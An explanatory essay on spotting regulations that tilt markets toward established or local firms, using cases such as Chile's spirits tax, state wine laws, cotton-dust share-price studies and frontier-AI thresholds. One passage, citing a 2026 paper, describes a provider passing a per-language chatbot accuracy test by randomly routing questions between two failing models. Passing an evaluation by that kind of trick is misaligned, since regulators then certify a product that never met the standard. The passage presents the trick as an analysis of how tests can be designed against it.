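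Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had both taken part in the campaign, and they failed in 2023. McCarty and Shahshahani think there is a strong case that the tests would have exposed the danger from rising interest rates earlier, though nobody can know whether this would have saved the banks. If they are right, the lighter rules protected the public less well than the stricter ones. The risk would then have justified the heavier burden on mid-sized banks before 2018, and the advantage those banks won over the largest banks would itself be a structural bias.

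## How to detect a tilt early

Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, but the change was not seriously tested until banks failed in 2023. Officials can often find signs of bias much sooner. Some methods require only a draft of the rule, others use companies' reactions when the rule is announced, and the rest use data on what companies do once it applies. The earlier methods are less certain, but a draft is much easier to change than a law that companies have already planned around.

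### Cost and delay by type of firm

Before adopting a rule, officials can tabulate how much money and time each type of firm would need to comply. They should group firms by more than size, because whether a firm already has a product on sale may matter more.

Suppose a draft rule requires a $300,000 laboratory test for every new heart monitor, and the laboratories are so busy that approval takes four months. A second draft requires the same test but licenses enough laboratories to cut the wait to one month.

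| Type of firm | Expected annual sales | Fee as share of sales | Sales missed in a four-month wait | Sales missed in a one-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established maker replacing an old monitor | $600 million | 0.05% | None | None |
| Foreign maker entering the market | $12 million | 2.5% | $4 million | $1 million |
| New maker with one product | $6 million | 5% | $2 million | $0.5 million |

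The established maker loses no sales because it can keep selling its old monitor. If half of each sale is profit, a four-month wait costs the new maker $1 million, more than three times the fee, so an estimate that covered only fees would leave out most of the burden.

The table should include the second draft because unequal burdens alone do not show a bias. Both drafts protect patients equally well, so the three extra months are a structural bias towards established makers. The fee is not a bias unless somebody can do the test for less. Officials should also check the figures, since these often come from firms that want to weaken the rule. They could ask laboratories for quotes, or compare the same firms' past forecasts with what they later spent.

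### Official checklists

Many governments use a standard list of questions to screen draft rules. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) includes one for finding laws that may restrict competition unnecessarily. The OECD advises governments to pay particular attention to policies that limit the number or range of firms in a market, what those firms can do, or their incentives to compete. The UK government asks its departments similar questions, plus one about consumers. Singapore's competition authority, CCCS, asks more concrete questions in its *Competition Impact Assessment Checklist*, such as whether a policy creates a licensing scheme for sellers or significantly raises the cost of entering or leaving a market.

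Those two questions would have flagged the official recognition of rating agencies and the strict standards for new power plants. But they would also flag most safety rules, since having to prove that a drug is safe, for example, raises the cost of entry. An official could easily have answered "no" to every question about the French threshold of 50 employees, because it bans nothing and keeps nobody out of a market.

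Other checks focus on small firms. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to analyse how a proposed rule would affect small firms and to consider lighter alternatives. An agency can skip the analysis if it certifies that the rule will not have a significant effect on a substantial number of them. GAO complained in *Regulatory Flexibility Act: Key Terms Still Need to Be Clarified* (2001) that the act does not define "significant" or "substantial" and that agencies interpreted them differently. The European Commission, through its "SME test", asks officials to consult small and medium-sized firms, estimate what a rule would cost them and consider ways to reduce that cost.

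Neither test covers all of the AI rules. The Commission assessed the AI Act before proposing it in April 2021, but lawmakers added the threshold of 10^25 operations during later negotiations. The American analysis applies to agencies' regulations, not to laws passed by Congress, so it would not cover the revenue tiers in the FRONTIER Act. Both tests also assess harm to smaller firms, so they could miss a rule that favours local firms over foreign ones of the same size.

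There is little evidence that such checks change rules. The OECD claims that countries including Greece, Mexico and Brazil have used its method to identify and amend "hundreds of restrictive regulations". But it is judging its own method, and these were large projects. In Portugal, for example, a team of economists, lawyers and competition experts reviewed the existing laws on transport and the self-regulated professions. In Greece, reforms to markets for goods and services needed a separate analysis of each market (OECD, 2016). A ministry that fills in a form about its own draft will do much less than this.

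*RPC case histories* (2020), guidance from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the British government's impact assessments, encourages departments to think more deeply about competition. This suggests that some had treated questions about it as a formality. Governments could measure a checklist's effect by publishing each draft before and after the check.

### Who stands on each side of a line

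If a draft rule contains a threshold, officials can list the known firms or products and see which side each one falls on. They should be suspicious if the threshold separates two rival groups almost perfectly and the rule's purpose does not explain why.

Chile, for example, planned a tax on spirits that named no drink or country. The rate was 27% of the price for spirits with up to 35% alcohol, then rose by four percentage points for each extra degree, up to 47% for anything above 39%. Pisco, a Chilean spirit, usually contained 35% alcohol or less, while imports such as whisky and gin usually contained at least 40%. About 75% of Chilean production would have faced the lowest rate and about 95% of imports the highest, according to *Chile* (1999), in which the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled against the tax.

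Chile replied that 63% of the spirits in the top bracket were Chilean. Both sets of figures can be right, because Chile made far more spirits than it imported. They fit a market in which about nine bottles in ten were Chilean:

| Tax rate | Chilean bottles | Imported bottles |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 675 | 5 |
| Between 27% and 47% | 63 | 0 |
| 47% | 162 | 95 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |
| Average rate | About 31% | 46% |

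Chile was right that its bottles make up 63% of the top bracket, but only 18% of Chilean bottles are in it. Finding a tilt requires comparing the share of each group that falls in each bracket, not which group is larger within a bracket.

The tax rate also rose steeply between 35% and 39% alcohol, which was odd because hardly any drinks fell in that range. About half of Chilean production was at exactly 35%, just below the rise. Chile said its aims included discouraging drinking and maintaining revenue, but it declined to explain how this rate structure would help. The WTO did not have to establish what individual legislators had intended, and thought it would be wrong to ask whether the tax was necessary for Chile's aims.

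Testing for structural bias requires checking whether a neutral rule could serve the same purpose. Chile taxed spirits at 27% if they were 35% alcohol and at 47% if they were 40%. A tax proportional to alcohol content that charged the same 27% at 35% alcohol would charge about 31% at 40%. If Chile needed more revenue, it could have raised the rate for every degree of alcohol. The higher tax on imports therefore looks like a structural bias.

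Massachusetts divided its wine market in a similar way. Wineries there normally had to sell through wholesalers, but an earlier state law let local wineries also sell directly to shops and customers. A court struck that law down in 2005 because it openly favoured local wineries. A new state law in 2006 let any winery, local or not, use all three routes if it made up to 30,000 gallons of grape wine a year. A larger winery had to choose between using wholesalers and shipping to customers, and could not sell directly to shops.

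All 31 wineries in Massachusetts made 24,000 gallons or less. All 637 wineries above the line were in other states, as Lynch (2010), in *Family Winemakers of California v. Jenkins*, explained when a federal appeals court struck down the new law too. The state argued that most of the small wineries it helped were also in other states. Whether that is a good defence depends on what one counts:

| Share below the 30,000-gallon line | Massachusetts | Other states |
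|---|---|---|
| Wineries that made at least a gallon | 100% | About 82% |
| Wine | 100% | About 2% |

Which wineries needed help matters more than either count. The state said it wanted to help wineries that suffered under the wholesale system. But only the 50–100 largest wineries in the country could reliably find wholesalers, so more than 500 wineries above the line had much the same problem as those below it. The wine industry calls a winery small if it makes up to 120,000 gallons, and the limit in federal tax law is 250,000. A line at 680,000 gallons would have helped all but the 30 largest producers, and would still have covered every winery in Massachusetts.

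There was also direct evidence of motive in this case. The law's sponsor said that it gave "an inherent advantage indirectly to the local wineries". A senator worried that the state's largest winery, which mostly made fruit wine, would soon outgrow the limit. Shortly afterwards, the legislature excluded fruit wine from the count.

Three months later, in *Black Star Farms LLC v. Oliver* (Trott, 2010), another appeals court upheld a similar law in Arizona. Only one Arizona winery had been above the 20,000-gallon limit when the law passed, but the court found no evidence that the limit had increased local wineries' share of the market. Arizona had not made larger wineries choose between wholesalers and other routes, and almost twice as many wineries from other states as from Arizona had obtained the necessary licences. In Massachusetts, 27 of the 31 local wineries had a small-winery licence,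 compared with 26 of more than 2,900 elsewhere. Even this difference is ambiguous, because small wineries in other states may not want to sell in Massachusetts.

Checking which wineries fall above and below the size limit would have raised the same suspicion in both states. In a state with a young wine industry, every local winery may be small, so an honest exemption for small wineries will look like local favouritism. A court needs stronger evidence than this before it strikes down a law, as Trott insisted. But an official who is still drafting the law can ask why the limit is 20,000 gallons, and change it if nobody has a good answer.

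### Tests that shut out safe products

Some rules require every product to pass a test instead of using a numerical threshold to separate firms. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a rule can exclude every AI provider that breaks it without excluding any that comply.

Suppose a chatbot must answer at least 85% of questions correctly in English and at least 85% in Spanish. One model scores 98% in English and 78% in Spanish, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that sends each question to one of the two at random will score 88% in both languages and pass, without improving either model. The regulator could reject every score that a mixture of failing models can produce, but it would also reject an honest competitor whose only model scores 88% in both languages.

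Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can avoid both errors only if every random mixture of failing results also fails and the set of failing results includes its boundary. A checklist usually breaks the first condition, because a product fails if it fails any one item. The trick in the example requires two models, so it would probably help large developers more than small ones.

The proof assumes that providers know how good their models are and respond rationally to expected profit. It also treats each provider separately, so it can show that a test would exclude a safe product but not how much a competitor would gain. Officials could still use it to find the weak points in a draft test.

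### Support and share prices at announcement

Once a proposal is public, a large company's support for a costly rule can be a warning that the rule favours it, as with Philip Morris and tobacco regulation. But the company may also support the rule because it already complies or wants one national standard. The specific wording it requests is better evidence. If a developer supports audits in general and asks for a standard that only its own method meets, officials should find out whether other methods work equally well.

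Share prices seem more objective, because investors lose money if they misjudge who will gain. Researchers compare a share's return on the day of an announcement with the return they would have expected from the market as a whole:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the share rises by 3% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is 1.8%. Positive abnormal returns for large firms and negative ones for their smaller rivals would suggest that investors expect the rule to favour the large firms.

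Research on the American cotton-dust standard shows how fragile share-price evidence of a tilt can be. Breathing the dust in textile mills can cause a lung disease called byssinosis, so in 1978 the federal workplace safety agency set strict limits on it. *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) linked the standard to a rise in textile companies' share prices, even though mills had to pay for new ventilation. A rule that makes an industry produce less may raise the price of its products enough to leave existing mills better off. *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) also studied share prices around the standard, but did not confirm that the companies had gained.

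Two such studies can disagree because investors rarely learn about a rule all at once. The agency proposed the cotton-dust standard in December 1976 and adopted it in June 1978, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981. If investors already think a rule is likely, the share price moves on the day of adoption by only:

(1 − p) × total effect

where p is the probability that they had given to the rule. If the rule will reduce a company's value by 5% and investors were 80% sure it was coming, the price falls by only about 1% on the day.

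A company's share price can even rise on the announcement of a rule that harms it. Suppose investors were certain that a rule would cost a company 6% of its value, but the final version will cost it only 4%. The shares then rise by about 2% when that version is announced. A researcher who looked only at that day might conclude that the company gains from the rule, when the rule was just less harmful than investors had expected. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding up the price reactions on every important date, but each extra date also brings in the effects of unrelated news.

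### Signs after a rule takes effect

After adoption, officials can measure what firms actually do, though other causes can produce the same patterns.

| What to measure | What it can reveal | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms just below a threshold | Firms are staying small to avoid the duties | False declarations, or a habit of reporting round numbers |
| Firms entering and leaving the market | The rule deters newcomers or closes small firms | A recession, or a technology that favours large firms |
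| Waiting times by type of firm | Newcomers wait longer for approval | Newcomers' products are more unusual and take longer to check |
| Refusals by type of firm | The approval test favours established firms | Newcomers submit weaker applications |

A refusal rate can hide a problem because it leaves out applicants who withdraw. Suppose 50 newcomers apply for a licence, 20 give up during a long wait, and the regulator refuses 3 of the remaining 30. The refusal rate is 10%, which may be no higher than for established firms, but only 27 of the 50 newcomers, or 54%, get a licence. Regulators should therefore also record withdrawals and ask why the applicants left.

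The timing of a review can also distort its findings. The number of suppliers on European websites dropped in the first week of GDPR enforcement but had recovered by the end of the year, so an early review would have exaggerated the lasting effect. An early review of a growth barrier would understate the effect, because little of it is visible at first. A regulator that reviews a threshold only once, a year after it begins, could easily clear a rule that will do much more damage later.

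A law can require a review whenever a chosen measure crosses a threshold, rather than relying on a single review date. For example, it could require one if newcomers wait at least 30 days longer than established firms for two quarters in a row. Lawmakers should choose the measure before the rule takes effect, when nobody yet knows exactly who will want to keep the rule.

An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a rule, whereas a review may change nothing. But an expiry date also lets the rule's opponents end it just by blocking the renewal. Attaching the expiry date to the feature that may be biased is safer. For example, a temporary exemption for existing products could end after three years while the safety duty continues.

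### Small numbers in frontier AI

Gourio and Roys could study bunching in France because their data had thousands of firms on each side of the threshold. Very few frontier developers are likely to have revenue near $500 million at any one time. Suppose there are four, and each is equally likely to be above or below the line if the law has no effect. All four will be below it by chance one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, so even the most lopsided result possible would miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

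Share prices are no better at revealing a tilt early. Many developers are not listed, and others belong to companies so large that the cost of compliance is too small to see in the share price. A rule that costs a $2 trillion company $50 million a year for ever reduces its value by $500 million, or 0.025%, if investors discount future costs at 10% a year. Its shares can easily move 1%, or 40 times as much, on an ordinary day.

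Regulators will learn more by listing the companies within, say, a factor of three of each threshold and using their growth rates to estimate when each will cross it. A government that cannot see private companies' accounts could ask those near a threshold for one confidential figure a year. The list would show which companies are likely to face the duties next, but not whether a company had deliberately stayed below a threshold.

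Waiting times for verifiers need even closer attention, because a queue can grow very quickly as spare capacity runs out. In the simplest model, with one verifier and requests that arrive at random, the average wait before work starts is:

W = ρ / (μ × (1 − ρ))

Here μ is the average number of assessments the verifier can complete in a year, and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. If μ is four, the waits are:

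| Requests per year | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3 months |
| 3 | 75% | 9 months |
| 3.6 | 90% | 27 months |

Real verifiers can hire staff or put urgent work first, so these waits are only illustrative. But they show why a regulator should track verifiers' spare capacity as well as their number. The regulator should also compare newcomers' waits with those of established clients, because a long wait for everyone is a different problem from a long wait for newcomers alone.

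To measure the burden of compliance, regulators could ask developers how many hours they spend on it and compare each developer's total with its number of staff. The totals should include hours bought from outside lawyers and engineers, since small developers are likely to rely on them more.

### A worked check of two provisions

The table applies these checks to the EU AI Act's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to the original FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a licensed verifier.

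| Question | EU AI Act threshold | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | To reduce large-scale risks from the most capable models | To judge whether the largest developers' safety plans are good enough |
| Who is above the line? | About 30 models in April 2025; number of companies **unknown** | Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months; number **unknown** |
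| Who is just below it? | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Who will cross it in 2027? | About 40 new models in the median forecast; small developers' share **unknown** | **Unknown** |
| What does compliance cost? | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Must a developer wait for approval before release? | No | No |
| How long is the wait for an assessor? | The Act does not require a licensed one | **Unknown**, since the bill is not law and has licensed nobody |
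| Who probably gains? | The largest developers, if the threshold stays fixed | Developers with little revenue, and established clients if verifiers are scarce |
| What would protect equally well? | Raising the threshold as the largest models grow, after testing the models that would drop out | Dropping the revenue test, and starting each hiring period when a verifier offers a place |
| Is there a structural bias? | Probably, as computation gets cheaper; size **unknown** | Probably, in the revenue test and the hiring period; size **unknown** |

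The cost of compliance is one of the gaps the Commission needs to fill soon, and it could ask providers to record the hours they spend on it. At the chip price in the earlier example, added duties of only $700,000 would equal 5% of the cost of training a model at the EU threshold, and a smaller sum would reach 5% once computation gets cheaper. The AI Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Adding each provider's size to that list would show how many small developers have crossed the threshold.

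In the United States, a company that just reaches the top tier averages about $1.7 billion a year in revenue. A verifier would have to charge more than $80 million a year to take 5% of that, so cost is unlikely to be the main source of bias. Congress would learn more by asking potential verifiers how many clients they could take and how soon.

### Using AI to assess AI policy

Checking every provision this way would take a lot of work, and American legislators alone have introduced hundreds of AI bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI to compare them. The tool splits a bill into overlapping 200-word passages and converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then compares the passages with 31 descriptions of policy aims, such as testing requirements or workforce training, and keeps the best match for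 each. The resulting scores measure how strongly a bill relates to five subjects, including safety, national security and antitrust. On a scale of 0 to 100, the EU AI Act scores about 61 for safety and 53 for national security.

The tool could help someone find every bill that mentions small developers, but not decide whether the bill favours them. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish between provisions that promote something, restrict it or make an exception. "Small developers must publish a safety plan" and "small developers need not publish a safety plan" could get almost the same score. Several of the experts they interviewed also warned that a law's effects depend on funding and enforcement, which may not be clear from its text.

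A general-purpose chatbot could list a bill's thresholds, exemptions and deadlines, then work out which duties hypothetical companies would have. Carvão and colleagues tested six commercial models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as scorers for the researchers' own categories. All three companies have an interest in how governments regulate AI, so a legislature should not rely on one company's model alone to judge a law that applies to that company.

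Researchers could test such a system on pairs of invented laws that differ in one detail, such as whether a newcomer gets 90 days or a year to comply. Real cases like the Massachusetts wine law would be a poor test, because the court's decision may be in the model's training data. People would also need to check a sample of the system's answers, because software can misclassify which side a text supports, as Macedoni and Weinberger's earlier algorithm probably did with lobbying reports.

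Even an accurate system would raise many false alarms if biased provisions were rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 provisions are biased, and the system catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 biased provisions and 95 unbiased ones, and miss five biased ones. Officials would have 140 provisions to examine instead of 1,000, but about two thirds of those would be unbiased.
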